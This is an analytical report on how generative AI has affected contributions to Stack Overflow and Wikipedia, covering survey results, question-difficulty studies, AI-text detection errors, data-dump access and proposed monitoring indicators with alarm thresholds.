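| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
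| I don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose an answer beginning with "I trust it", even those who trust AI only for low-risk tasks. Counting only the two answers that mention many tasks gives 23%, so whether trust rose or fell from the previous year's 31% depends on how the answers are grouped.

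Stack Overflow is more careful in *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which acknowledges that a neutral option added in 2025 drew some answers away from the other options, and that a change to the question about tasks makes direct comparison with 2024 "tricky".

### Reactions to the company's AI plans

Some contributors' reasons for leaving may have less to do with chatbots than with the company's decision to sell access to their work. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, studied how contributors reacted to four announcements between April 2023 and July 2025. The net score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes:

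| Announcement | Views | Net score | Net downvotes per 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Developer Survey | 13,306 | −131 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT integration | 23,820 | −216 | 0.9 |
| Google partnership | 25,520 | −459 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI partnership | 56,117 | −1,065 | 1.9 |

Relative to views, the announcements of the two partnerships were about twice as unpopular as the others. This fits the complaints, many of which were about credit and payment. "We are literally curating Google's data set for free," one contributor wrote. The site's voting rules can't explain the negative scores, since a user needs 125 reputation points to vote a post down but only 15 to vote one up.

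The researchers analysed 81 of the 328 posts in these discussions in detail, all by people with more than 1,000 points, which only 9% of active users have. The sample therefore reflects the views of experienced contributors and includes almost no newcomers. Its members are also likely to be more critical than experienced contributors as a whole, because people who don't mind a partnership have little reason to write about it. Of the reactions about payment, 99% were negative, but this doesn't mean that 99% of contributors object.

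Some people did more than complain. The 2023 strike letter had signatures from 125 moderators. After the OpenAI partnership in May 2024, some users deleted or garbled their own posts, and moderators reversed an unusual number of edits around that time. Such sabotage damages existing answers as well as the flow of new ones.

Scholtz and colleagues refer to a "mass exit of contributors" but don't follow individual accounts, and they say they can't draw causal conclusions. Protest is also weak evidence of departure, since the people protesting are still on the site. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* reports that after the strike some contributors moved to the rival sites Codidact and TopAnswers, and others archived the site's data. Researchers could find out how common leaving was by comparing the retention of users who criticised the partnerships with that of equally active users who hadn't commented.

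### Where the questions go instead

Developers can now take their questions to many places, most of which leave no public record. In the 2026 survey, 83% of respondents search online for answers and 70% ask an AI agent. For specific answers, 72% turn to the people they work with, 63% to the code and 60% to documentation. Respondents could choose several sources, so these figures show which are common but not how many of the questions each receives would otherwise have gone to Stack Overflow.

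The 70% may understate how many people get answers from AI, because some get them through a search engine. Someone who types an error message into Google and reads the AI-written summary at the top will probably say that they searched.

AI has become especially common among learners, who used to ask many of the site's basic questions. In a survey smaller than its annual one, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 64% of developers use AI to learn, compared with 44% in 2025 and 37% in 2024. The most common reason, given by 28%, was "starting from scratch". The smaller survey may have reached different people, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but a rise is consistent with the retention figures for newcomers.

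Some problems no longer become questions, because a coding agent that runs a program, reads the error and fixes it may leave the developer with nothing to ask. In the 2026 survey, 61% of those who develop with AI said they use it for debugging. Asking them where they took their questions would miss these cases, since they would not think of them as questions.

Other questions have moved to places that are at least partly public. Issue trackers such as GitHub Issues are the closest substitute because their answers stay public, but each tracker covers only one project. Members of a Discord or Telegram group may see an answer posted there, but it soon scrolls out of view and search engines usually can't find it. The evidence for both moves comes mostly from individual developers' accounts, so it's unclear whether these venues have taken 1% of the missing questions or 20%.

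A survey could be more accurate if it asked people about the last problem that stopped them, including where they went first, where they found the solution, and whether anyone else can now read it. Each person would describe only one problem, so the shares for each source would add up to 100%.

Developers are unlikely to return to Stack Overflow with the problems they still handle without AI. Only 20% of those who develop with AI use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Problems with these systems often involve a company's own software and data, which employees can't post on a public website, so they are more likely to ask a colleague.

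## Changes in what is written

How much a fall in questions matters depends on which questions people have stopped asking. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, published in September 2026, Han and colleagues studied more than two million Stack Overflow questions from the two years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after it. They measured how difficult the questions were and whether their subjects were common or rare.

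### Measuring difficulty

Four trained annotators sorted 324 questions into basic, intermediate and advanced, and all four agreed on only 124. The researchers used those 124 to check an open language model from the Qwen family. The model then classified 30 randomly chosen Python questions for each day of the five years, or 54,600 in total.

| Level | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years after |
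|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100%, so individual figures may be a few points off. A single week's sample has only 210 questions, so the final 53.8% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Neither problem could produce a change this large.

Misclassification is a more serious concern. The researchers checked the AI annotator only on the 38% of questions that four human annotators agreed on. If the model made the same mistakes throughout the period, the levels would be wrong but the trend would be real. The trend could be false if the model tends to rate longer questions as harder, because questions also became longer. A second language model gave similar results, but it could have the same tendency.

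Han and colleagues therefore also measured cyclomatic complexity, which requires no judgement because it counts the decision points in a piece of code. A program that runs straight through scores 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. Across 13 programming languages, the code in questions was 4.9% more complex by November 2025 than its earlier trend predicted. This is some evidence that questions became harder, but the increase is far smaller than the more than threefold rise in the share of advanced questions. Complexity is a crude measure of difficulty, since a hard problem can involve a single line of configuration. Chatbots may also have written some of the code, which their users then posted on Stack Overflow when it failed.

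To test whether the change began with ChatGPT, the researchers fitted an interrupted time series to the weekly share of each level:

share = a + bt + cA + dAw

- t is the number of weeks since the start of the data, and b is the trend before the release.
- A is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, so c is any sudden jump.
- w is the number of weeks since the release, so d is the change in the trend.

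For questions with common tags, which are nearly all questions, d was +0.26 percentage points a week for the advanced level, −0.14 for intermediate and −0.13 for basic. Over 156 weeks, 0.26 points a week adds up to about 41 points, slightly more than the observed rise. This suggests the advanced share was hardly changing before the release.

There is no comparison group, however, so changes to the site itself could have contributed. The Staging Ground, for example, would have raised the advanced share if it mostly held back beginners' questions.

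### Difficult questions also became rarer

Han and colleagues conclude that easy knowledge erodes first while more complex and less common knowledge "persists". This is true of its share of questions, but the number of such questions can fall even as their share rises. Applying the paper's percentages to the site's monthly totals gives a rough estimate of that number. Snapshots give different counts for December 2025, so this calculation uses 3,740 questions, the midpoint of the August and October counts.

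| Level | November 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 36,600 | 250 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 58,200 | 1,300 | −98% |
| Advanced | 16,400 | 2,000 | −88% |

The number of advanced questions fell by about seven-eighths, a smaller proportional fall than for basic questions. The shares come from Python questions only, while the totals cover every subject, so the table is an illustration and not an estimate. It is still safe to conclude that the number of advanced questions fell, because total questions fell by about 97%, far more than the rise in the advanced share could offset.

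The number of advanced questions on Stack Overflow seems to have fallen sharply only in 2025. If their share of all questions rose steadily after ChatGPT's release, the site received about 200,000 of them in 2022, 180,000 in 2023, 140,000 in 2024 and 50,000 in 2025, a drop of almost two-thirds in the last year. Through 2024, the questions people stopped asking were overwhelmingly easier ones, so it was reasonable to say that advanced questioning "persists". Better chatbots are a likely reason for the 2025 drop, although the departure of experts could also have discouraged people from asking.

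These figures are only weak evidence of how much new knowledge the site has lost. In Sun's model, the archive grows when people solve new problems, but difficult problems aren't always new. An advanced question can repeat an old one, while the first question about a new library can be basic.

### Common topics lost share

Han and colleagues also expected chatbots to replace questions most easily on subjects with plenty of training data. They used a program that groups texts by meaning to sort the Python questions into 50 topics, then compared the ten most common before ChatGPT with the ten rarest. The common topics included loops and NumPy, a library for numerical work, while the rare ones included testing tools and Kafka, a system for handling data streams. At first, the common topics made up about 35% of questions and the rare ones about 8%. After ChatGPT's release, the common topics' share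 fell and the rare ones' share rose.

The ten most common topics could have lost share without AI, because some of them rank that high only while interest in them is at a temporary peak. The researchers largely ruled this out by repeating the analysis on data from 2019 to 2022, where they found no similar shift. They report this check for the topic mix but not for difficulty.

New products are another complication. The tag for OpenAI's programming interface counts as rare because few people used it before ChatGPT, but its share then grew almost 19-fold, from 0.008% to 0.150%. People probably asked about the interface because it was new and popular, which has little to do with how well chatbots could answer.

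The researchers also argue that easy questions declined almost entirely within common subjects. The evidence for this is weak, because the trend in the basic share fell by nearly the same amount for common tags (0.13 points a week) as for rare ones (0.11). Only the fall for common tags is statistically significant, but rare tags account for about 0.2% of all tags on Python questions, so their weekly shares depend on very few questions and a real decline would be hard to detect.

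A comparison of 30 programming languages provides better evidence. Questions declined in all 30, but more steeply in languages that had more questions before ChatGPT. This agrees with del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' result for the first six months. The number of questions before ChatGPT explained only 23% of the variation in the decline, so other differences between languages mattered more.

Early changes in the topic mix were small. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research in which the busiest topic on Stack Overflow lost about 1.6% of its links to other topics within four months of ChatGPT's release.

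### Longer questions in the first six months

In *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, Helic and Santos found that the average question grew by 11.5%, from about 39 lines before ChatGPT's release to about 43.5 by late May 2023. Answers grew from 20.5 lines to 22. Questions had shown no such growth a year earlier.

They also found a shift towards harder questions. To measure difficulty, they trained a classifier on 2,360 exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. LeetCode labels each exercise easy, medium or hard. The classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy when tested on examples left out of the training data.

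That score probably overstates how well the classifier works. Each exercise appeared four times, each time with a solution in a different programming language. If the researchers split these 9,440 examples at random, about 99% of the test examples had another version of the same exercise in the training data. LeetCode exercises are also self-contained puzzles, while people on Stack Overflow often describe broken code without knowing what is wrong with it.

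By this classifier's ratings, medium questions became more common and easy ones less common after ChatGPT's release, but hard ones showed no clear change. The shift was small, between 4% and 11% of a standard deviation in the three largest subject groups. Han and colleagues found a much larger rise, and it was in questions at the highest level of difficulty. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Han and colleagues followed the site for three years instead of six months, and their advanced level includes questions about complicated software frameworks, which have no equivalent among LeetCode's puzzles.

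Longer or harder questions are not always better. Helic and Santos also report that average scores fell by about 50% for questions and 40% for answers over their two years of data. But newer posts had less time to collect votes, so the drop isn't good evidence that quality fell.

### AI-written text in the totals

Both studies mostly treat posts after 2022 as the work of people, because Stack Overflow bans AI-written posts. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the ban isn't perfectly enforced, so chatbots may have written some of the extra text. The same problem affects counts of articles and edits. If a site still gains 1,000 articles a month but language models now write 250 of them, human output has fallen by a quarter even though the monthly count is unchanged.

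The Korean Wikipedia offers a rare chance to measure AI's contribution directly. In 2025, a volunteer there released WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate articles from English or draft new ones. An editor has to review the result, and the software tags every edit made with the tool. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, used these tags to calculate WikiVault's share of activity in its first months:

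| Measure | WikiVault's share |
|---|---|
| Editors | 0.1% |
| Edits | 0.6% |
| New articles | 11.1% |
| Text added | 27.0% |

The shares differ so much because the average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes of text, compared with about 400 for the average other edit. An analyst who measured added text could therefore mistake the work of 55 people using a language model for a surge of human writing, but would barely notice the tool in a count of edits.

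Most of this text was translation. It gives Korean readers more to read but adds little to what was already in the English edition. Song and colleagues also found that the translations carried over English editors' judgements about what to include. Growth in one language edition can therefore overstate growth in the commons as a whole.

### How much of Wikipedia's new text is AI-written

AI-written text on Wikipedia is usually not labelled, so researchers rely on detectors to find it. In the best-known estimate, from a 2024 study by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of German, French and Italian ones, according to The Living Library's *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*.

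Other estimates cover different kinds of text. Huang et al. (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, put the influence of language models at about 1% in certain categories of articles. This figure may be lower because it isn't limited to new articles. Wiki Education, which helps university students write for Wikipedia as coursework, used the AI detector Pangram to check 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022, mostly by new editors. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8% (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*). That average includes articles from before ChatGPT's release, so the share among later articles must be higher.

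Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the share of students' added text flagged by Pangram, an AI detector, peaked in the spring of 2025. The organisation then began automatically warning students when their work was flagged, and the share fell to just above 10%. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises, so this figure doesn't mean that a tenth of the students' published text is AI-written. The share may have fallen partly because students learned to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much Pangram misses.

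The 5% figure from 2024 is probably out of date. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was lowest, at 11.6%, among the few hundred most linked-to domains. These include Wikimedia's but also sites with very different rules, so 11.6% is not an estimate for Wikipedia.

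### How detectors err

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It can flag human writing, and it can miss AI writing. The share of articles it flags is

flagged = sp + f(1 − p)

- p is the true share of AI-written articles.
- s is the share of AI-written articles that the detector catches.
- f is the share of human-written articles that it wrongly flags.

Researchers can estimate f by running the detector on texts from before ChatGPT, when almost everything was human-written. Visokay and colleagues did this with web pages from before 2022 and found that f depends on the kind of page. The freely available version of Pangram wrongly flagged fewer .gov and .edu pages than Binoculars did, but more .com pages. Such differences matter most when AI-written articles are rare. Suppose 5% of an encyclopedia's new articles are AI-written and two detectors each catch 90% of those. If one also wrongly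 flags 8% of human-written articles and the other never flags human writing, the first would flag about 12% of all new articles and the second 4.5%.

Brooks and colleagues set their detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. If it then flags 5% of new articles, about one in five of the flagged articles is human-written. In that case, 4.5% of new articles are AI-written if the detector catches 90% of such articles, but 8.2% are if it catches only half.

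That second rate is much harder to establish, because nobody knows which unflagged articles are AI-written. Researchers usually estimate it by having language models write sample texts, and the result depends heavily on the samples. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested four widely used detectors on Wikipedia text by GPT-4o. All four were more than 93% accurate when the model had simply written an article on a given title. When it had done what editors more often ask for, such as continuing a paragraph or summarising an article, accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

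Detectors that the researchers trained on these tasks did better, with about 90% accuracy on summaries but only about 65% on single sentences reworded to sound neutral. Estimates of AI-written articles therefore leave out much of the AI-assisted editing of existing articles, where most of Wikipedia's upkeep takes place.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) suggests why AI editing is harder to detect than AI writing. Text that a language model wrote from scratch has a recognisable style, but human text that a model has edited doesn't consistently have one. Some words were still much more common in the AI-edited texts than in the human ones. "Notably", for example, was 27 times as common.

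AI detectors also have trouble with documents that mix human and AI writing. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a test in which the detector Pangram rated a published article 93% human, although the article openly included many passages by ChatGPT. Pangram also classified identical sentences differently when the text around them changed. The test covered only one document, so it doesn't give an error rate, but many Wikipedia articles also mix human and AI writing.

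Detection errors also differ between languages. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars caught only 15% of AI-written text in languages other than English. The lower shares of AI-written text that Brooks and colleagues found in German, French and Italian may therefore be partly due to detectors missing more of it.

Detectors measure trends in AI writing more reliably than levels, as long as their errors stay constant. The Pew Research Center compared two versions of Pangram on web pages and found that both showed a similar rise in AI writing, while some of their largest disagreements were on pages from before ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki relied on the same principle when they compared changes in average scores on Reddit instead of labelling individual posts. But errors may not stay constant on Wikipedia, because newer models write differently and people have more reason to disguise AI text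 now that the rules forbid it.

### Wikipedia's rules and the clean-up

In August 2025, the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets editors nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. A later guideline barred people from using language models to write new articles from scratch. In March 2026, after a discussion among more than 40 editors, the English Wikipedia extended the ban to text in existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use language models to suggest improvements to their own writing and to help with translation. The German edition had adopted a similar ban in February, with almost two-thirds of voters in favour.

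The English guideline warns editors not to judge text by style alone, because detectors make mistakes. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that some people naturally write like a language model, so editors should check whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies and look at the author's other recent changes.

These rules also affect the statistics. Suppose people create 1,000 articles a month, 50 of them with AI, and editors begin deleting those 50. A count of surviving articles falls by 5%, even though people create as many as before. A detector run on the surviving articles would find almost no AI text, although people are still submitting it. Counts of new articles before and after August 2025 are therefore comparable only if they include the deleted ones.

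Cleaning up AI-generated text takes far longer than generating it. Invented sources were relatively rare in the articles Pangram flagged for Wiki Education, according to hapticpaper's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). More often, the source was real but didn't support the sentence that cited it, so a reviewer had to find and read it. If each check takes five minutes, checking an article with 20 citations takes an hour and 40 minutes. Wiki Education's staff also spent considerable time moving articles back to drafts, cutting them down to a few reliable sentences or recommending deletion.

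Wiki Education can pay staff to do this and ask its students to confirm each claim. Elsewhere on Wikipedia, volunteers do this work. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* said that more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed". Reeves and colleagues found that a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of the work on policies and coordination, so fewer people are available for the extra work.

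Even permitted AI text has to be reviewed and repaired. On the Korean Wikipedia, people using the WikiVault tool produced articles faster than the community could review them. Editors organised extra reviewing and eventually limited how much people could use the tool. Reviewing and repairing also generate edits, so a rising edit count may mean that volunteers are spending their time on AI text instead of improving other articles.

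Automated quality scores are unlikely to reveal the damage, because they typically rely on features that a language model can easily supply, such as an article's length, structure and number of citations. AI-text detectors are also a poor measure of quality, which doesn't depend only on whether a person or an AI wrote the article. A more direct measure is how often cited sources support the claims in a random sample of articles. This is slow to produce, but it doesn't require knowing who or what wrote the text.

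## Monitoring that exists and monitoring that has been proposed

Anyone can follow questions, edits and pageviews on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia using data the two organisations publish. This data is general-purpose, however, and both organisations have changed what they count or release since 2023. Researchers have proposed monitoring designed to detect a decline, but most of it has not been implemented.

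### What Wikimedia publishes

The Wikimedia Foundation releases daily pageviews for each language edition, counts of devices, edits and editors, and the edit history of every article. The pageview data begin in July 2015, according to Lyu and colleagues. The monthly clickstream file records how readers reached each article, but it omits their countries and any count below 10. The Foundation keeps the detailed logs for only 90 days, so it can't use a better bot filter to correct the counts from earlier years.

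The Foundation's engineers discuss changes to the counts in public, but on many separate pages of Wikimedia Phabricator. Someone who downloads a series of pageviews has to suspect that a filter changed before they can find out when. The Foundation also currently pays analysts to track visits from Google and Wikipedia's place in Google's results.

### Stack Exchange's data dumps

Stack Exchange has released bulk copies of its public content, called data dumps, since 2009. It released them monthly until January 2011, when it switched to quarterly releases because of the work involved, according to Stack Overflow's *Creative Commons Data Dump Jan 11* (2011). By then the dumps included the full revision history of posts, so outsiders could measure edits to existing posts as well as new posts. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, took over hosting in January 2014, according to Stack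 Overflow's *Stack Exchange CC Data Now Hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014).

The company switched off the automatic upload of its data dump in March 2023, and the June dump didn't appear. The developer news site DevClass reported that Jody Bailey, the chief technology officer, said the company had stopped it "until we could put guardrails in place" against AI companies. The company restored the dump after protests, according to the project page of *se data dump transformer*, a volunteer's tool for downloading and converting the files.

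The April 2024 data dump was the last that Stack Exchange sent to the Internet Archive. That July, the company began requiring users to download the files from their account settings and agree not to use them to train a large language model. It may refuse future downloads to anyone who passes the data on for that purpose, according to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*. Users objected that the Creative Commons licence forbids extra restrictions.

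This condition doesn't prevent anyone from counting questions. It could affect a study that trains its own language model to rate how difficult questions are, but not one that uses an existing model.

The practical obstacles are larger. Each download covers one site and its discussion forum, and a user quoted in Meta Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process* counted 364 separate forms for the whole network. A moderator called the new process "a series of potholes and speedbumps" rather than a brick wall. That description is fair for a study of Stack Overflow alone, but a programme comparing many sites would have to repeat the process for each site every quarter.

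Volunteers do much of this work and share the results. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) is a 91.6-gigabyte copy of the whole network, and *Stack Exchange data dump*, a later community release, includes data up to 31 March 2026. One version of the company's terms prohibited redistributing the files without permission, so the legality of a monitoring programme that relies on these copies may be uncertain.

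The volunteers also report that Stack Exchange put fabricated entries into its data dumps, starting with June 2025, apparently as watermarks. They had found none in the December 2025 dump when they uploaded it, according to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump (2025-12-31)*. Fabricated entries distort the counts for recent months far more than those for older ones. Adding 100 fabricated questions to each month would raise the count by 0.05% for March 2014 and by about 10% for September 2026.

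Analysts can filter out the known fabricated entries using a public list of their formats that volunteers maintain. A user who compared the complete files of several smaller sites found added entries but no altered posts, according to *Timeline for Fabricated data in posts.xml for multiple/all data dumps*. The same user warned that unannounced changes had damaged people's trust in the dumps. The volunteers also accuse the company of quietly changing its published checksums, short codes used to verify that a copy is identical to the original.

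The Stack Exchange Data Explorer, the source of the well-known chart of monthly questions, is easier to use than the data dumps but gives outsiders less control. It cuts off long queries, and the company can withdraw it at any time, as a moderator pointed out in *Timeline for June 2023 Data Dump is missing* (2023). Anyone who has downloaded a dump can keep using it.

The Explorer and the dumps also lack posts by people who have deleted their accounts, even when those posts are still on the site, according to a report listed in Stack Exchange's *Questions tagged [data-dump]*. If people who leave are more likely to delete their accounts, this omission makes retention look too high, as the omission of deleted posts does.

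### Counts that outsiders keep

OECD.AI, the AI observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, publishes a series on Stack Overflow that covers only questions and answers about AI. According to its *Stack Overflow Methodological note*, it selects posts using a list of more than 60 tags, such as "neural-network" and "computer-vision". The list contains no tag for ChatGPT or for OpenAI's programming interface, so the series misses some of the newest subjects. The series could also rise because more people work on AI, even while the rest of the site shrinks.

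The OECD.AI series measures how often people in one country answer questions from another, which a count of questions does not show. As of June 2022, however, OECD.AI could assign only about 25% of posts to a country, and that share was falling. It rates quality by votes. A score of zero or less is low, 1 to 4 is medium and above 5 is high, so a score of exactly 5 has no category.

Poleg's independent dashboard gets the number of questions in each complete month from Stack Exchange's API. It stores only the total and reuses it to reduce API requests. Later deletions therefore don't change the chart, but the chart may compare months that were counted at different ages. If the dashboard first counted March 2014 in 2026, that month's total already reflected 12 years of deletions, while a recent month's reflected only days or weeks.

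Copies of the numbers elsewhere on the web are less reliable. *Public Knowledge Will Survive in Exactly One Place* gives 108,563 questions for November 2022, about 0.5% below KIberblick's count, a harmless difference. Uzwyshyn's *The Great Knowledge Worker Paradigm Shift* gives 321 for January 2026, probably another count of an unfinished month. Using that figure hardly changes the fall since 2014, which becomes 99.8% instead of 98.6%, but 321 is only a ninth of the full month's count.

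Researchers who study Reddit often rely on archives that outsiders build by copying posts as they appear. Reddit cut off the best-known archive, Pushshift, in 2023. These archives can keep posts that people later delete, which removes one source of bias but raises privacy concerns. Gaps in the record are also a problem, because placebo tests need several continuous years of data from before ChatGPT.

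### Proposals from researchers

Kallel and El Louadi propose a dashboard of "cognitive-commons health" with three indicators: how often people contribute to open repositories, how varied and novel are the problems they solve in public, and how fast new general knowledge enters shared stocks. Contribution rates are easy to measure on both sites, but judging novelty requires experts to read samples. The third indicator is the hardest to measure, because a new article or answer may only repeat what is already available elsewhere.

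They would treat a lasting gap between private productivity and public contribution as an early warning. But such a gap can open without harming the commons, for example if programmers finish 30% more work with AI and publish as many solutions as before. The warning would be more useful if it also required public contribution to fall.

Kallel and El Louadi also want to separate how much active contributors do from how many contributors leave. On the English Wikipedia, for example, the remaining editors each do more than editors did in 2007, so a programme that tracked only work per person would have reported an improvement.

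One proposal is to monitor several public venues at once, or obtain data on private ones through partnerships, to find out whether knowledge has disappeared or moved. For Stack Overflow, that could mean also counting resolved problems in GitHub Issues. If those rose by as much as Stack Overflow questions fell, programmers would have moved their problem-solving to another public venue.

Lovett proposes indicators for professional expertise, which is a different kind of commons:

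| What it measures | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Stock of expertise | Entry-level employment; share of practitioners who can work independently |
| Renewal | How quickly newcomers become able to work independently; entry-level hiring |
| Individual knowledge | Accuracy without AI |
| Skill with AI | Accuracy with AI; detection of a planted error |
| Ability to check AI | Detection of plausible but wrong AI output |
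| Free-riding by employers | Entry-level hiring relative to AI adoption; spending on training |

Lovett offers these untested measures as a research agenda, and most need payroll records or examinations that volunteer sites don't have. Following each cohort of newcomers separately would transfer well, as would error detection, which is a good measure of upkeep. Nobody should plant errors in Wikipedia, but experts could find existing errors in a random sample of articles and use the edit histories to see how long each had survived.

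Lyu and colleagues make a narrower proposal, which is to monitor edits over time because contributors may react more slowly than readers. Anyone could begin with Wikimedia's public data. Keeping the groups of articles comparable is difficult, since newer models can imitate articles that GPT-3.5 couldn't. If researchers update the classification, articles move between groups, and that alone may change the trend. If they don't, the group that AI supposedly can't replace becomes a steadily worse comparison. A programme could publish results using both the original and updated classifications.

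Noroozian and colleagues set out questions without specifying indicators. Besides undersupply, they ask about the closure of the open web, outdated licences and technical standards, AI-written content, and who pays for the traffic from crawlers. They also request a standard that distinguishes AI crawlers from search engines and web archives. Such a standard would also help with monitoring, because a site could count how many pages companies copy for each purpose, at least for crawlers that identify themselves accurately.

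These proposals for monitoring have no published results yet, apart from the single indicators that the sites and independent dashboards already provide.

### What AI companies could report

AI companies hold some of the most useful data. *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, by Vincent and Pham, uses a simple model to describe a "commons score", the share of what people produce that ends up in the commons. Outsiders can't calculate this score because they can't count solutions in private chats. The paper also calls for rules or company policies that would make data from AI use more open and portable. If users could export their chats with coding agents, for example, a panel of volunteers could show researchers which problems they had solved privately.

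Vincent's *On healthy data flow in the AI age* lists an April 2026 proposal for records in a common format that would link training data, the work of people who evaluate AI, and the resulting output. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) suggests a public data trust that would license training data to AI developers in return for a share of their revenue, along with ways to verify which data the developers use. Tarkowski's 2025 white paper for Open Future and the Open Source Initiative includes reciprocity and compensation among six priorities for data governance. None of these proposals is a working reporting scheme.

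For Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a monthly report from each AI company would need to include at least how many pages the company fetched and why, how many visitors it sent back, and how often its answers drew on each site. The last would be the hardest to define, because a model can use what it learned in training without looking anything up. Counting answers that cite a page would be a reasonable start, because it is easy to do.

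The report should give the counts as well as the ratio. Suppose a company fetches 5 million pages and sends 100 visitors, or one for every 50,000 pages. By halving its crawling, it could improve the ratio to one in 25,000 without sending any more visitors. That would lower the site's costs but would not help recruitment. Sites can check part of the report against their own logs, although crawlers that disguise themselves would be missing from both.

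### What a sound programme needs

A monitoring programme should record the date of every count and compare months using counts taken equally long after each month ended. Suppose people post 1,000 questions in June and 1,000 in July, and the site deletes 20% of each month's questions during the following month. A query in early August finds 800 questions for June and 1,000 for July, so posting appears to have risen by 25%. If the programme counts each month's questions a week after the month ends, it finds no change. Counting them again after 90 days and after a year would show how many had been deleted.

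Old data dumps could provide some of this information for past years. Each dump preserves the questions that existed on its date, so someone with a 2014 dump could count how many questions from March of that year have since disappeared. This would help settle whether deletion makes the long decline look too large or too small.

The programme also needs a public log of changes in measurement methods. Each entry should give the date, the affected series and the size of the change, measured by running the old and new methods side by side. For bot filters, this overlap should last several months and the log should give separate results for each country, because the share of traffic from disguised bots varies, as the Brazilian surge of 2025 showed. If the new filter counts 94 million human pageviews in a month when the old one counts 100 million, multiplying earlier figures by 0.94 would be accurate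 only if that share had stayed constant.

Researchers should choose comparison sites before they see the results. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate of Wikipedia's lost search visits was three times as large when they used Japanese articles for comparison as when they used German or French ones, so someone who chose the comparison afterwards could report a small or a large loss. The list of comparison sites can change if a site closes or blocks access, but the programme should publish the reason and continue the old comparison for as long as it can.

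Hardly any comparison site is now free of AI's influence, so a comparison can show that Stack Overflow is doing worse than similar sites but not how large AI's total effect is. New products that reach countries at different times, as AI Overviews did, offer a better way to measure this effect. A monitoring programme has to collect data by country or language before the launch, because the baseline can't be recovered once the logs are gone.

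The programme should also run placebo tests on each comparison and publish the results with the main estimate. These requirements apply to every indicator in the table, which also lists a specific safeguard for each.

| Indicator | What it reveals | Main confounder | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions or articles | Additions | Deletion; changes in what the site accepts | Count each month at fixed ages; log rule changes |
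| Share of new questions answered within two weeks | Whether people who answer are leaving | Deletion of unanswered questions | Count soon after the two weeks end; include deleted questions if possible |
| Edits to articles or posts at least a year old | Upkeep | Bots; repairs to AI-written text | Separate bots; have experts classify a sample of edits |
| First-time contributors, and how many are active after 60 days and a year | Recruitment | Changes in how the site identifies people | Publish numbers as well as rates; separate temporary accounts |
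| Departures of established contributors | Loss of experience | Pauses that look like departures | Wait six months before counting a departure |
| Human pageviews | Reading on the site | Disguised bots | Run old and new filters side by side |
| Visits from search engines and chatbots | Whether other services still send readers | Changes in ranking; seasons | Compare languages or countries over several years |
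| Share of new text that detectors flag | AI's part in the additions | Detector errors | Retest on text from before 2022 and on text by new models |
| Expert checks of a random sample | Quality of the stock | Reviewers becoming stricter or more lenient | Mix in items from earlier rounds without telling the reviewers |

No single row can show that a commons is healthy. Sun's test for departing volunteers, for example, requires both of the first two rows. The bot filter is the first thing to check when pageviews fall but visits from search hold steady.

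The last row differs between the sites. On Wikipedia, reviewers would check whether the cited source supports a claim. On Stack Overflow, they could run the code from old answers on current versions of the language, and could automate much of that work.

### When to raise an alarm

An alarm level is a value that prompts an investigation. The programme should set it before anyone sees the latest figures, since people who have seen them can easily choose a level that confirms what they believe.

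A single threshold won't suit every series. At Ibrahim and Zaki's placebo dates, an alarm set at −10% would have gone off at least once for Reddit's informational communities and every time for its curiosity communities, even though ChatGPT was not the cause. Each series' threshold should reflect how unusual a fall is in its own history.

Tracking several indicators also produces more false alarms than tracking one. If each of the nine in the table had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, there would be at least one false alarm in 37% of months. The programme could set a stricter threshold for each indicator or wait for a fall to last three months. Waiting fits Kallel and El Louadi's advice to look for lasting declines rather than temporary adjustments, and it would have avoided most of the confusion over Stack Overflow's questions in June and July 2026.

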